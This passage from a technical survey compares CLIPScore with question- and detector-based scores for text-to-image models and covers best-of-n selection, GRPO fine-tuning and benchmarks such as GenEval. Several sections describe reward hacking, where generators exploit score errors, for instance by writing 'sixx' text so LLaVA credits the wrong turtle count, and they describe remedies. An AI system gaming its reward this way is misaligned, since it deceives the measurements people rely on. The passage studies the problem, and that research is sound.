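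A larger pool can lead to a worse selection because it is more likely to contain an image whose score is far too high. If 2% of a generator's images have a flaw that raises their score above that of any good image, best-of-n picks a flawed image 28% of the time from a pool of 16, 73% from a pool of 64 and 99% from a pool of 256.

The other evidence is a human evaluation of the top four images from each pool. At all three pool sizes, people judged that TextNorm's choices matched the prompt better than those of the other four scores, and they also found them better looking than the choices of CLIP and BLIP-2. The evaluation did not include images picked at random, so it shows that CLIP selects less well than TextNorm, but not that selecting with CLIP is worse than picking at random.

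Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, made the missing comparison using FLUX.1-dev, a newer and stronger generator. For each result on T2I-CompBench, they generated about 64 images from different starting noises and kept the one with the highest score. The table compares this selection with generating a single image. The aesthetic score rates appearance without using the prompt.

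| Selected by | Colour | Shape | Texture | Spatial relations | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.769 | 0.519 | 0.629 | 0.243 | 0.617 |
| Aesthetic score | 0.762 | 0.512 | 0.583 | 0.259 | 0.616 |
| CLIP | 0.801 | 0.572 | 0.701 | 0.299 | 0.646 |
| ImageReward | 0.830 | 0.627 | 0.736 | 0.315 | 0.679 |

Selecting images with CLIP improved scores in every category, though less than selecting with ImageReward. The first three columns come from a question-answering model and the fourth from an object detector, so the gains weren't measured with CLIP itself. Selecting for appearance alone brought almost no improvement, which suggests that CLIP selection did more than favor attractive images.

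On the 200 DrawBench prompts, using CLIPScore to choose among about 96 images lowered the average aesthetic score slightly, from 5.79 to 5.68. But a grade out of 100 from Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which covered faithfulness, visual quality and three other qualities, rose from 84.3 to 86.2. Ma and colleagues call choices that follow a score's biases "verifier hacking". They argue that selection limits the damage because it doesn't change the generator, which would have produced the same candidates anyway.

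### TextNorm

To compare the prompt with the alternative texts, TextNorm calculates the prompt's share of the total. Write *r* for the original score, *y* for the image, $x_0$ for the prompt and $x_1$ to $x_m$ for the alternatives. The new score is

$$r^X(x_0,y)=\frac{e^{r(x_0,y)/\tau}}{e^{r(x_0,y)/\tau}+\sum_{j=1}^{m}e^{r(x_j,y)/\tau}}$$

This is the same kind of share as in CLIP's training loss, and τ has the same role.

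In the earlier example of the dogs in hats, the wrong image had the higher cosine with "a dog in a red hat". Suppose "a dog in a blue hat" is the only alternative and τ is 0.01. The right image has cosines of 0.29 and 0.27 with the two texts, so the prompt's share is e²⁹/(e²⁹ + e²⁷), or 0.88. The wrong image has cosines of 0.32 and 0.34, so the prompt's share is 0.12. The wrong image's general advantage raises both of its cosines equally, so it cancels out of the share.

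Kim and colleagues published CLIP's scores for two real images made for the prompt "a deer and an orange":

| Text | First image | Second image |
|---|---|---|
| "a deer and an orange" | 0.385 | 0.301 |
| "a deer" | 0.314 | 0.314 |
| "a deer and two oranges" | 0.368 | 0.295 |
| "a deer-like orange" | 0.344 | 0.304 |
| "an orange-like deer" | 0.348 | 0.321 |

With τ = 0.01, the prompt's share is 0.82 for the first image and 0.07 for the second. The low share shows that other texts fit the second image better than the prompt does. A user couldn't judge from the score of 0.301 alone whether that image is acceptable.

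For counting prompts, a simple rule can supply the alternatives by changing the number. For more complicated prompts, GPT-4 wrote them, using examples of mistakes that image generators often make. Over the whole benchmark, normalising PickScore with GPT-4's alternatives raised its average AUROC from 0.764 to 0.780, while random alternatives lowered it to 0.641. Adding ImageReward, normalised in the same way, raised the average from 0.780 to 0.822. The tested version of TextNorm, which does not use CLIP, therefore gains more from combining two preference models than from normalisation.

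### Fine-tuning Stable Diffusion

Kim and colleagues also fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on each score, using 30 of the prompts and two methods. In the supervised method, they generated 100 images per prompt and trained the model on the ten with the highest scores. In the reinforcement learning method, they generated new images, scored them and updated the model's weights, repeating this for up to 500 rounds.

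The team's pictures show fine-tuned generators leaving out objects, adding unrequested ones, drawing the wrong number of objects and ignoring relations between them. Another set, which includes images from a generator trained on CLIP, shows both faithfulness and realism getting worse with excessive optimisation.

The human evaluation compared generators fine-tuned on TextNorm with the original Stable Diffusion and with generators fine-tuned on ImageReward and PickScore. It did not include CLIP, so the study's only evidence that training on CLIP did harm is pictures. With supervised training, TextNorm won about twice as many comparisons on matching the prompt as its rivals, with similar image quality. With reinforcement learning, which optimised more strongly, its lead in faithfulness was larger but image quality fell, so a better score didn't remove the trade-off between the two.

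The rule for when to stop training may have made the damage worse. The team used the version of the generator that first reached the maximum number of images scoring above the original's. By that point, the quality the score is meant to measure may already have passed its peak.

### Generators trained with CLIP as the reward

The contrary results come from training with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares images made from the same prompt. *Reinforcement Learning Meets Masked Generative Models* (Luo, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used it to train Show-o, a 1.3-billion-parameter generator, and called the method Mask-GRPO. Show-o builds an image from a grid of tokens, each representing a small part of it. All the tokens start hidden. At each step the model predicts every hidden token, keeps the most probable predictions and hides the rest again.

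Reinforcement learning has to raise or lower the probability of such a step, so the team first had to define that probability. Their main definition multiplies the probabilities of the tokens that the model keeps by the chance that the other tokens would have ranked below them. Multiplying the probabilities of all the predicted tokens worked poorly.

*SimpleAR* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) and *RubricRL* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained generators that produce their tokens one after another. *SimpleAR* trained two sizes of its own model, and *RubricRL* trained generators built on the language models Phi3 and Qwen2.5. The table gives their GenEval results before and after training with CLIP as the reward. GenEval checks images mainly with an object detector.

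| Generator | Total | Two objects | Counting | Position | Colour attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show-o | 0.53 → 0.73 | 0.52 → 0.90 | 0.49 → 0.69 | 0.11 → 0.35 | 0.28 → 0.59 |
| SimpleAR, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.53 → 0.59 | 0.73 → 0.82 | not reported | 0.22 → 0.26 | 0.23 → 0.38 |
| SimpleAR, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.61 → 0.63 | 0.87 → 0.90 | not reported | 0.27 → 0.28 | 0.33 → 0.45 |
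| Phi3 | 0.76 → 0.81 | 0.89 → 0.92 | 0.46 → 0.53 | 0.72 → 0.77 | 0.59 → 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.52 → 0.57 | 0.53 → 0.62 | 0.25 → 0.28 | 0.36 → 0.38 | 0.28 → 0.33 |

Colour attribution, which tests attribute binding by requiring two objects to have their own colours, improved for all five generators. Show-o's FID on COCO captions also improved, from 9.24 to 8.32 (lower is better), so there was no sign of a general loss of image quality.

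CLIP also did well against other rewards. Wang and colleagues got higher totals with CLIP than with HPSv2 at both model sizes. CLIPScore ranked first on Phi3 and second on Qwen2.5 among the six existing rewards that Feng and colleagues tested. Their proposed reward, in which OpenAI's o4-mini checks each image against ten criteria, did better, with totals of 0.85 and 0.60.

Show-o's gain is by far the largest, but its starting score is uncertain. Luo and colleagues took other models' results from earlier publications and seem to have done the same for the original Show-o, which they list at 0.53. Wang and colleagues list it at 0.68. The two figures may refer to different versions or settings, but starting from 0.68 would reduce the gain from 0.20 to 0.05.

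The other two generators improved only slightly at counting. GenEval has 80 counting prompts, and the figures are consistent with four images per prompt, or 320 in total. If so, Phi3 produced 22 more correct images and Qwen2.5 produced eight more, a gain that could easily be due to chance.

### How GRPO turns scores into updates

GRPO generates a group of *G* images for each prompt and converts each image's reward $R_i$ into an advantage:

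$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Training makes images with a positive advantage more probable and images with a negative advantage less probable, while limiting how much any one update can change. Many versions also include a KL penalty, which grows as the generator moves away from its original behaviour.

Suppose four images for the same prompt have cosines of 0.311, 0.312, 0.314 and 0.315. Their mean is 0.313 and their standard deviation is 0.00158.

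| Score | Difference from the mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.311 | -0.002 | -1.26 |
| 0.312 | -0.001 | -0.63 |
| 0.314 | 0.001 | 0.63 |
| 0.315 | 0.002 | 1.26 |

Scores of 0.293, 0.303, 0.323 and 0.333 are ten times as far apart but give the same advantages, so GRPO makes equally strong updates in both cases. The wider gaps might separate right images from wrong ones, while the narrow gaps might come from a slightly different background.

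### Groups with nearly equal scores

*Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the reward hacking in GRPO to this division by the standard deviation, which exaggerates the advantage most when the scores are closest together. The paper lists three remedies: leaving out prompts whose images get nearly equal scores, using a reward that distinguishes images better, and changing the advantage formula.

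Their own method changes the formula by raising each difference from the mean to a power greater than one. With a power of two, an image 0.02 above its group's mean counts 100 times as much as one 0.002 above it. The method then scales the results by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of the single group.

The comparison with DanceGRPO, an existing GRPO method, used a reward that mixes CLIP with a version of HPSv2. DanceGRPO raised Stable Diffusion 1.4's GenEval total from 0.42 to 0.51 but lowered FLUX.1-dev's from 0.66 to 0.54, and FLUX.1-dev's counting score fell from 0.74 to 0.52. The new method reached totals of 0.53 and 0.67, respectively, although FLUX.1-dev's counting score still fell, to 0.64. In the DanceGRPO run on FLUX.1-dev, the HPSv2 reward rose but CLIPScore did not, so overoptimisation of CLIP is an unlikely cause of the decline.

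*Pref-GRPO* (2025) reports a similar problem when HPSv2 is the only reward. The reward kept rising while the images became badly oversaturated. HPSv2's scores varied less within a group of images than those of another reward, UnifiedReward, and the images degraded sooner with HPSv2.

Mask-GRPO uses the first of the three remedies. It records the standard deviation of the rewards in each group and generates a new group whenever that value is in the lowest tenth of those recorded so far. Without this filter, Show-o's total was 0.60 instead of 0.73. With both the filter and a KL penalty, it was 0.62. The gain without the filter, 0.07, is close to the gains of 0.02 to 0.06 in the other two studies, so Show-o's exceptional result seems to depend on using the filter and omitting the KL penalty.

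Some of the difference may also be due to chance. Luo and colleagues describe the training as unstable, and without the KL penalty it collapsed when they raised the learning rate from 0.000003 to 0.000005. The filter is also crude. It discards a group of six equally good images, whose ranking would be mostly noise, but keeps a group whose scores differ only because of the lighting.

### The relative correctness explanation

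Luo and colleagues knew that CLIP is weak at counting and attribute binding. They explain the gains by saying that GRPO needs CLIP only to score the better images in a group above the worse ones. The scores don't have to show whether any single image is right.

To check this, they generated ten images with the right number of objects, for prompts such as "a photo of four vases". They scored each image against its own prompt and against versions of the prompt with the number halved and doubled. Each image scored highest with the correct prompt. The average score on the 100 scale was 35.2 for the right number, 31.0 for half and 31.7 for double.

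This tests whether CLIP can choose the right caption for an image, but GRPO needs a score that ranks images for the same prompt, and a score can do well at one task and badly at the other. A suitable test would score images of two, four and eight vases against the prompt "four vases". The caption test was also easy because it didn't require CLIP to distinguish three objects from four, and it used only ten images.

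TIA2 provides the right kind of evidence for the explanation, and CLIP's AUROC of 0.595 on TIA2's counting prompts weakly supports it. GenEval asks for two, three or four objects, and CLIP did better on two and three in TIA2 than on larger numbers. The explanation may therefore be correct even though the check doesn't support it.

### CLIP's part in GenEval

Training a generator on CLIP could raise its GenEval result without improving the images, because *GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) partly relies on CLIP. To check an object's colour, it crops the image to that object, replaces the background with grey and uses CLIP ViT-L/14 to pick from the possible colours. This affects two of the six categories, single colours and colour attribution. The other four use only the object detector.

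The overlap can't explain most of Show-o's improvement. The total is the average of six categories, and the two graded with CLIP account for 0.06 of the 0.20 gained. Even without that 0.06, the total would have risen by 0.14. Counting and position, which are graded without CLIP, both improved.

The colour results call for more caution. A generator trained on CLIP might learn to produce unusually strong colours that ViT-L/14 recognises easily, and the experiment with *GLIDE* suggested that errors can carry over from one CLIP model to another. However, the check classifies each object's colour separately, so the generator still has to colour each object correctly to pass, unless the classifier makes a mistake.

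### Other reasons for the gains

Training may turn a weak signal into a reliable one by averaging. Each Mask-GRPO update used 96 images, six for each of 16 prompts. If half of them show the right number of objects, and the scores of right and wrong images follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.595 means that the right images score about a third of a standard deviation higher on average. With that small a gap, the score is a poor guide to which image in a single pair is right. But the average of 48 right images exceeds the average of 48 wrong ones about 95% of the time, and training repeats the comparison at every update.

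Best-of-n selection doesn't benefit from averaging over many images, as fine-tuning does, because each choice depends on the scores of single images. This could explain why CLIP is only modestly good at selecting images but useful as a reward for fine-tuning. Averaging also strengthens consistent errors during fine-tuning, such as a slight preference for plain backgrounds.

The generators may also have improved in ways that have little to do with counting or binding. An image can pass the position or colour attribution test only if both objects appear, and CLIP is good at detecting missing objects. Show-o's two-object score rose from 0.52 to 0.90. If its other two scores had risen only in proportion, position would have gone from 0.11 to 0.19 and colour attribution from 0.28 to 0.48. By this rough estimate, drawing both objects more often explains a third of the gain in position and two thirds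 of the gain in colour attribution. It explains much less for the smaller SimpleAR model, whose colour attribution score rose by 0.15, when a proportional rise would have been only 0.03.

Rewards with no special ability to count can have similar effects. *DRM* (2026) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on a reward learned only from human preferences, and the model's GenEval scores rose from 0.50 to 0.80 for counting and from 0.52 to 0.70 for attribute binding. Human preferences depend partly on whether an image matches its prompt, so this reward may contain some information about object counts.

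A reward may also improve a generator without teaching it a new skill. *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* (2026) analyses a generator trained on a rule based on GenEval. Its attribute binding score rose from 0.54 to 0.85, but mostly on prompts that the original model already got right in some of its attempts. If a generator already produces some correct images, training on even a mediocre ranking of its samples could make them more common.

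Another important difference between the studies is the amount of training. Kim and colleagues ran up to 500 rounds of 256 images on 30 prompts, or over 4,000 images per prompt at the maximum. Feng and colleagues went through 11,000 training items three times, with 16 images per item each time, or 48 images per item in total. Training on a few prompts for so long gives the generator far more opportunity to exploit CLIP's errors on those prompts. Ma and colleagues also cite earlier work by Clark and colleagues, in which extensive fine-tuning on CLIP could lead a generator to produce a single type of high-scoring image.

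Longer training with other rewards also damages images. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the generator Janus-Pro for about 3,000 steps, using a preference model, an object detector or a vision-language model as the reward. They did not test CLIP. With all three rewards, the images developed faults such as duplicated limbs and merged objects. With the preference model, the measurements began to collapse soon after step 1,200.

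Even so, the trained models did better than the original on WISE, a benchmark that measures consistency with the prompt, realism and appearance. The model trained on the preference reward, for example, rose from 0.24 to 0.30 on consistency and from 0.36 to 0.45 on realism. A model can therefore score better on a benchmark and still produce images with visible faults, so the GenEval gains don't rule out the kind of damage in Kim and colleagues' pictures.

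### An experiment that could reconcile the results

The studies differ in their generators, prompts, training methods and measurements, so comparing their results can't show which difference matters. A direct test would train one generator with CLIP as the reward, once on a few prompts for many rounds and once on many prompts for a few rounds, each with and without the filter for low-variance groups. At regular intervals during training, people would judge the objects, count, colours and realism in images from each version and from the original generator, without knowing which had made each image. The prompts for these images would be new to the generator and would include numbers above four.

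A control run could test whether counting improves because of CLIP's response to numbers. The generator would still receive the prompt "three dogs", but the reward would compare the image with "dogs". If counting improved just as much, the number in the reward text could not be the cause. A similar run could leave colours out of the reward text.

At each stage, the researchers could also label 50 new images per prompt, as in TIA2, and calculate how well CLIP ranks them. If training first makes the images more faithful and later spoils them, the AUROC might fall towards 0.5 or below while the average score keeps rising. The 2025 gains could then be an early stage of this process, and the damaged images in Kim and colleagues' work a late one.

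## Scores based on questions and object detection

The studies that trained generators with CLIP graded most of the results with object detectors, because a score is unreliable for evaluating a generator trained to optimise it. Other researchers replace CLIPScore, either by checking the parts of a prompt separately or by asking a vision-language model about the image. TIFA, VQAScore and GenEval are three well-known replacements, and they handle the prompt "two red cups and a blue plate" differently. For this prompt, a generator might make one correct image, one with two blue cups and a red plate, and one with three red cups and a blue plate.

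### TIFA

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *TIFA*, use the language model GPT-3 to turn a prompt into questions. GPT-3 first picks out the prompt's elements, which here would be "two", "red", "cups", "blue" and "plate". It then writes two questions for each element, one whose right answer is yes and one with several answers to choose from:

| Element | Yes-or-no question | Multiple-choice question |
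|---|---|---|
| cups | Are there cups? | What is there besides a plate? |
| two | Are there two cups? | How many cups are there? |
| red | Are the cups red? | What colour are the cups? |
| plate | Is there a plate? | What is there besides the cups? |
| blue | Is the plate blue? | What colour is the plate? |

A second language model, UnifiedQA, answers the questions from the prompt alone. TIFA drops any question on which the two models disagree, which removes most questions that the prompt doesn't settle. When people checked 1,000 of the remaining questions, they found only seven unreasonable. Finally, a visual question-answering model answers the questions from the image. With *N* questions, the score is the share it gets right:

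$$\text{TIFA}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\left[A_i^{\text{VQA}}=A_i\right]$$

If the model makes no mistakes, the correct image scores 1. The image with swapped colours fails the four colour questions and scores 0.6, and the image with an extra cup fails the two number questions and scores 0.8. The failed questions also show the user what is wrong with an image, which a CLIPScore cannot do.

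Hu and colleagues had people rate 800 images that five generators made from 160 prompts. TIFA's rank correlation with the ratings was 0.60, and CLIPScore's was 0.33. Kendall's tau was 0.47 for TIFA and 0.23 for CLIPScore. They asked raters to base their marks on how many elements of the prompt were missing or wrong, which resembles TIFA's method, so the comparison may favour TIFA somewhat.

TIFA's accuracy depends on its question-answering model. The recommended one, mPLUG, matched people's answers on 84.5% of about 1,000 questions. If its errors were independent and equally common on every question, it would answer all ten questions about a perfect image correctly only 19% of the time. The model also has to choose an answer when the object in question is missing. If the prompt asks for a blue plate and the image has no plate, answering "blue" to "What colour is the plate?" would still earn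 a point.

### VQAScore

Question-based methods can also fail when they generate questions from the prompt. In *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024) tried the prompt "someone talks on the phone angrily while another person sits happily", and one method produced the question "is the someone talking angrily?" *GenAI-Bench* (2024) reports similarly nonsensical questions for prompts that real users wrote.

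VQAScore avoids the split by asking a single question: Does this figure show "two red cups and a blue plate"? Please answer yes or no. The score is the probability that the model gives to "yes". With **i** for the image and q(**t**) for the question made from the text **t**, it is

$$\text{VQAScore}(\mathbf{i},\mathbf{t})=P(\text{“Yes”}\mid\mathbf{i},q(\mathbf{t}))$$

Using the probability of "yes" instead of the answer can help when a model answers "yes" both for an image that matches the prompt and for one that doesn't, because the probability may still be higher for the matching image. Models can make this mistake often. On one set of questions about Winoground images, the model LLaVA-1.5 answered "yes" to 80% of the questions whose correct answer was "no".

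The best version uses CLIP-FlanT5, which joins CLIP's image encoder to the language model FlanT5. FlanT5 receives the question together with vectors for patches of the image, so the question and the image can each influence how the model processes the other, which a dual encoder does not allow. The result fits the earlier evidence that CLIP's image encoder records which colour belongs to which object but that the cosine reflects little of this information. Lin and colleagues also trained the combined model on public question-answering data, which probably accounts for part of the improvement.

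On Winoground, VQAScore had an image score of 57.5 and a group score of 46.0. CLIPScore with ViT-L/14 scored 11.5 and 7.8, and people scored 88.5 and 85.5. When TIFA used the same model as VQAScore, CLIP-FlanT5, its group score was only 16.0, so most of VQAScore's advantage over TIFA comes from how it questions the model.

Lin and colleagues then compared the scores with human judgments of generated images:

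| Test set | Measure | CLIPScore | TIFA | VQAScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrawBench | AUROC | 0.491 | 0.734 | 0.853 |
| EditBench | AUROC | 0.606 | 0.678 | 0.770 |
| COCO-T2I | AUROC | 0.637 | 0.720 | 0.850 |
| Pick-a-Pic | Choice between two images | 76% | not reported | 84% |

On DrawBench, CLIPScore did no better than guessing. VQAScore's lead over CLIPScore was much smaller on Pick-a-Pic, where the test was to pick the image people preferred. That set had only 100 pairs, so the lead of eight pairs could be due to chance.

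Other researchers have also found VQAScore better than CLIPScore. Elfatairy and colleagues tested it on 600 labelled images, many made from negated prompts. Its tau (multiplied by 100) was 38.8 when the question covered the whole prompt, while six similarity and preference scores, including CLIPScore, reached at most 27.7. Newer general-purpose models reached up to 49.2 with the same kind of question.

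### GenEval

Ghosh and colleagues check images mainly with an object detector, a network that outlines each object it finds and labels it. For the cups and plate, the program would take these steps:

1. It runs the detector on the image and collects everything labelled as a cup or a plate.
2. It counts them and requires two cups and one plate.
3. It crops the image to each object and uses CLIP to choose the object's colour from a list.
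4. If the prompt mentioned a position, such as "left of", it would also compare the objects' locations.

The image passes only if every check succeeds. GenEval's prompts are simpler than this one, because none of its six tasks combines a number with colours for two objects. *Anchoring and Steering Diffusion* (2026) describes the benchmark as 553 prompts, built from templates for the six tasks, with four images per prompt.

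The next table shows how the three methods would score the example images. The VQAScore values are invented, and the other scores assume the models make no mistakes.

| Image | TIFA | VQAScore | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two red cups, blue plate | 1.0 | 0.90 | pass |
| Two blue cups, red plate | 0.6 | 0.20 | fail |
| Three red cups, blue plate | 0.8 | 0.55 | fail |

A detector can check only the kinds of object it was trained to find. COCO, a common source of training data for detectors, has labels for cups but not plates, so this prompt would need a detector with a larger vocabulary. Hu and colleagues object that detector-based scores also miss activities, materials, weather and much else that people ask for.

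Ghosh and colleagues report strong agreement between GenEval and people. Elfatairy and colleagues built a detector pipeline on GenEval's prompt format. On the 600 images, its tau was 65.1, more than twice that of the best similarity or preference score. It accepted 85% of the images that people accepted, and people agreed with 79% of its acceptances. The pipeline uses newer detectors than GenEval, and the team partly fitted its thresholds to the same images, so GenEval itself may do worse.

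### Ordering images by their errors

High correlations with human ratings don't show which score best ranks images for one prompt. *Who Evaluates the Evaluations?* (2024) introduced T2IScoreScore to test this. It arranges the images for each prompt in an error graph, which starts with correct images and branches into images with more and more mistakes. For the cups and plate, one branch might lead from a correct image to one with a blue cup, then to one with a blue cup and no plate.

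The test checks two things:

- **Ordering.** Scores should fall as mistakes accumulate along a branch.
- **Separation.** The scores of images with one set of mistakes should differ clearly from those of images with another.

Each graph has between 4 and 76 images, and the whole set allows 93,000 pairwise comparisons. On some of the ordering tests, simple similarity scores such as CLIPScore were competitive with the more elaborate question-based scores.

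This result and those of Hu and colleagues can both hold because the tests differ. Their ratings cover images from 160 prompts, so differences in CLIPScore between prompts can lower the correlation. An error graph tests only the order of images for a single prompt, which those differences don't affect.

Tied scores may also limit TIFA. With ten questions it can give only 11 scores, so images with one cup too many or one too few both get 0.8. CLIPScore almost never gives two images the same score. This difference could help explain why Wiles and colleagues found TIFA better at grading individual images but CLIP better at choosing between two images for the same prompt.

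### GenEval and better generators

A fixed test can become less accurate as generators improve. Suppose a detector wrongly rejects 10% of correct images and wrongly accepts 10% of incorrect ones. If half of a generator's images are correct, the errors cancel out and the measured accuracy is 50%. If 98% are correct, the measured accuracy is 0.98 × 0.9 + 0.02 × 0.1, or about 88%, and about five out of six images that fail the test are correct. A new generator's style may also differ from the pictures the detector learned from, which would add to the detector's errors.

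GenEval scores are now high enough for this to matter. *RAISE* (2026), a method that repeatedly checks and revises an image, scored 0.94 overall, including 100% on the two-object task and 98% on the colours task. Show-o had reached 0.73 after training with CLIP.

*EPIC* (2026), another method for improving images during generation, treats the original GenEval as a secondary test because of its saturation and drift. The team asked GPT-5.5 to re-examine 227 of the method's images that GenEval had rejected. GPT-5.5 disagreed with GenEval on some images in every category, including counting, position and colour attribution. Because the check covered only rejected images, it can't show how many wrong images GenEval accepts, and GPT-5.5 may also make mistakes.

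Kamath and colleagues introduced GenEval 2 in 2025 in response to this drift. According to *UniEvo-VL* (2026), it has 800 prompts, 100 at each complexity level from 3 to 10 basic elements. The prompt about cups and a plate has five by TIFA's count.

GenEval 2 returns to question-based scoring with Soft-TIFA, which uses a vision-language model to answer questions about each element of the prompt and combines the results as both an arithmetic and a geometric mean. The geometric mean penalizes a single serious failure more heavily. If four elements score 1 and the fifth scores 0.1, the arithmetic mean is 0.82 and the geometric mean is 0.63.

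Some GenEval 2 prompts are already too easy. *CAST* (2026) reports that FLUX.2-dev, without further training, averaged at least 0.95 on 150 of the 800 prompts. *CAST* also trains generators with the same vision-language model that grades them on GenEval 2, so a generator could raise its score by exploiting that model's errors. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) guards against this by asking a second model, InternVL3.5-38B, the same questions. This check is useful, although two models can make the same mistakes.

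### Cost and repeatability

CLIPScore is far faster than TIFA. TIFA with mPLUG takes about 1.6 seconds per image on a data-centre graphics card, or fewer than 40 images a minute, while Hessel and colleagues scored roughly 4,000 image-text pairs a minute with CLIPScore on a consumer card. The comparison is rough, because Hu and colleagues processed one question at a time and batches would be faster. They also point out that the time matters little for a benchmark, since generating the images takes longer, but could rule out using TIFA to filter billions of web images.

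In *RA-ClipScore*, Lu, Kucherenko and colleagues (2026) argue for similarity scores on the grounds that they need less computation and are more repeatable. Their method needs about 20 billion operations for one pass through the network, compared with 529 billion for mPLUG and 1,060 billion for the version of CLIP-FlanT5 they list. TIFA would need a separate pass for every question. Detector pipelines can also be efficient. Elfatairy and colleagues built one that used 6.3 gigabytes of graphics memory, a tenth of what the most accurate vision-language judge needed, and took slightly less time per image.

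Lu and colleagues argue that their score is always the same for the same inputs, while the results of vision-language judges depend on the model. This argument is strong against judges that run on a company's servers, because the company can change the model at any time. It is weaker against VQAScore, which anyone can compute with a downloaded model that stays the same. Hu and colleagues worried that GPT-3 might change, so they published a fixed set of 25,829 questions and an open model for writing new ones.

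RA-CLIPScore measures how strongly each image shows an attribute such as "eyeglasses" by comparing patches of the image with two texts, "This is a photo of eyeglasses" and "This is a photo without eyeglasses". It then compares the results for a set of generated images with those for the training images. This can show that a generator produces too many bald heads, but not whether one image follows its prompt.

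The method recognised attributes of faces with 79.75% accuracy, hardly above CLIPScore's 79.44%. Its results also depend on how the user words the two texts. When Lu and colleagues compared the same two image collections using four different wordings, the most prominent attribute stayed the same, but the full rankings agreed only moderately (0.454 on a scale from 0 to 1). Lu and colleagues acknowledge that CLIP is weak at composition, counting and negation, and present their score as a complement to question-based scores.

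### Writing the number instead of drawing it

A generator can learn to exploit a vision-language model just as it can exploit CLIP. Black, Janner and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 with a method called DDPO in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023). To train for prompt faithfulness, they had the vision-language model LLaVA describe each image and based the reward on how much of the prompt's meaning the description contained.

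Training with this reward worked well for prompts about animals doing human activities. The original generator never succeeded at some of them, such as "a dolphin riding a bike", but after training the images matched their prompts much better. They also became more like cartoons, although the reward did not explicitly favour that style. Black and colleagues suggest that cartoons may be easier for LLaVA to recognise, or that most pictures of such scenes in the generator's original training data were illustrations.

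When prompts asked for a number of animals, the generator learned to write text that looked like the number instead of drawing the right count. One image had "sixx ttutttas" written above eight turtles. LLaVA apparently treated the text as evidence of six turtles, so the generator received the reward without learning to count. The same exploit might work on TIFA's question "Are there six turtles?" It would not work on a detector that only counted the turtles, although training could exploit the detector's errors in other ways.

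Black and colleagues also trained generators on ImageReward with four prompts, including "four wolves in the park". For that prompt, a separate measure of visual appeal began to drop within the first 25,000 scored images. They had no general remedy, and picked the last version of each generator before its images began to get worse. They also cite earlier research suggesting that a KL penalty may be no more effective than stopping training early.

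### How other rewards distort images

In their study of reward hacking with Janus-Pro, Hong and colleagues compared three rewards: a preference model (HPS), an object detector (Grounding DINO) and a vision-language model trained to judge whether an image matches its prompt (ORM). HPS led to bright, oversaturated colours and worse scores for whether the right objects were present. Grounding DINO and ORM led to simple scenes with the objects in the centre and lower scores for visual quality. VQAScore, which the team used only for monitoring, did not rise consistently with any of the rewards.

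Duplicated limbs and merged objects appeared with all of these scores. To find out why, the team collected 202 pairs of images, one with such faults and one without. HPS gave the faultless image the higher score in 108 pairs, about what guessing would give. Grounding DINO gave both images the same score in 143 pairs, and ORM did so in 149. A detector can recognise a tennis racket even when its shape is impossible, so training on the detector's score does nothing to correct the shape.

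Combining HPS with Grounding DINO made the improvements steadier, but the images were still oversaturated and distorted. ArtifactReward was a better remedy. It gives the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B an image with a question about whether it contains unrealistic faults, and rewards a higher probability of "no". A program improved the question's wording automatically, using about 200 example images. ArtifactReward gave the faultless image the higher score in 161 of the 202 pairs.

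Adding it to the other rewards made the images more realistic on WISE, where the original Janus-Pro scored 0.36 for realism:

| Reward | Realism without ArtifactReward | Realism with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|
| HPS | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| ORM | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.48 | 0.58 |

Consistency with the prompt also improved in all four cases, but only by 0.004 to 0.025. ArtifactReward is itself a judgment by a vision-language model, and it was wrong on 39 of the pairs, so longer training might exploit it as well.

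### Penalising only suspicious images

*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar failure with a reward for legible text. A program read the writing in each image and compared it with the text the prompt asked for. An existing training method raised this reward, but the images became noisy, with blurred backgrounds and other visible faults.

The usual remedy is a KL penalty, and a formula in the paper shows what it can and can't do. If training with the penalty finds the best possible solution, the probabilities of two images $x_1$ and $x_2$ have the ratio

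$$\frac{P(x_1)}{P(x_2)}=\frac{P_0(x_1)}{P_0(x_2)}\times e^{[r(x_1)-r(x_2)]/\beta}$$

Here $P$ is the probability after training, $P_0$ is the probability under the original generator, $r$ is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the original generator is equally likely to produce either image, but an error in the score gives the first 0.2 more reward. With β = 0.1, the first image becomes about 7 times (e²) as probable as the second. With β = 0.02, it becomes about 22,000 times (e¹⁰) as probable. A strong penalty therefore limits the damage from false rewards, but it also limits the benefit of genuine ones by the same factor.

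GARDO applies the penalty only to images whose reward looks suspicious. It calculates the share of other images in the batch that each image beats on the reward, and does the same for two other scores, ImageReward and a predictor of visual appeal. The image's uncertainty is its share on the reward minus the average of its shares on the other two scores. If an image beats 95% of the batch on legible text but only 30% on ImageReward and 20% on appeal, its uncertainty is 0.95 - 0.25 = 0.70. He et al. found that penalising the roughly 10% of images with the highest uncertainty was enough to prevent reward hacking.

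The method also periodically replaces the reference generator with a recent version, so that the penalty doesn't hold back real progress, and gives extra weight to good images that differ from the others. In the reported experiments, it reduced reward hacking and produced more varied images without slowing learning. The protection depends on the two extra scores. If an image wrongly gets a high value from all three scores, its uncertainty stays low and it escapes the penalty.

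### CLIP as a safeguard

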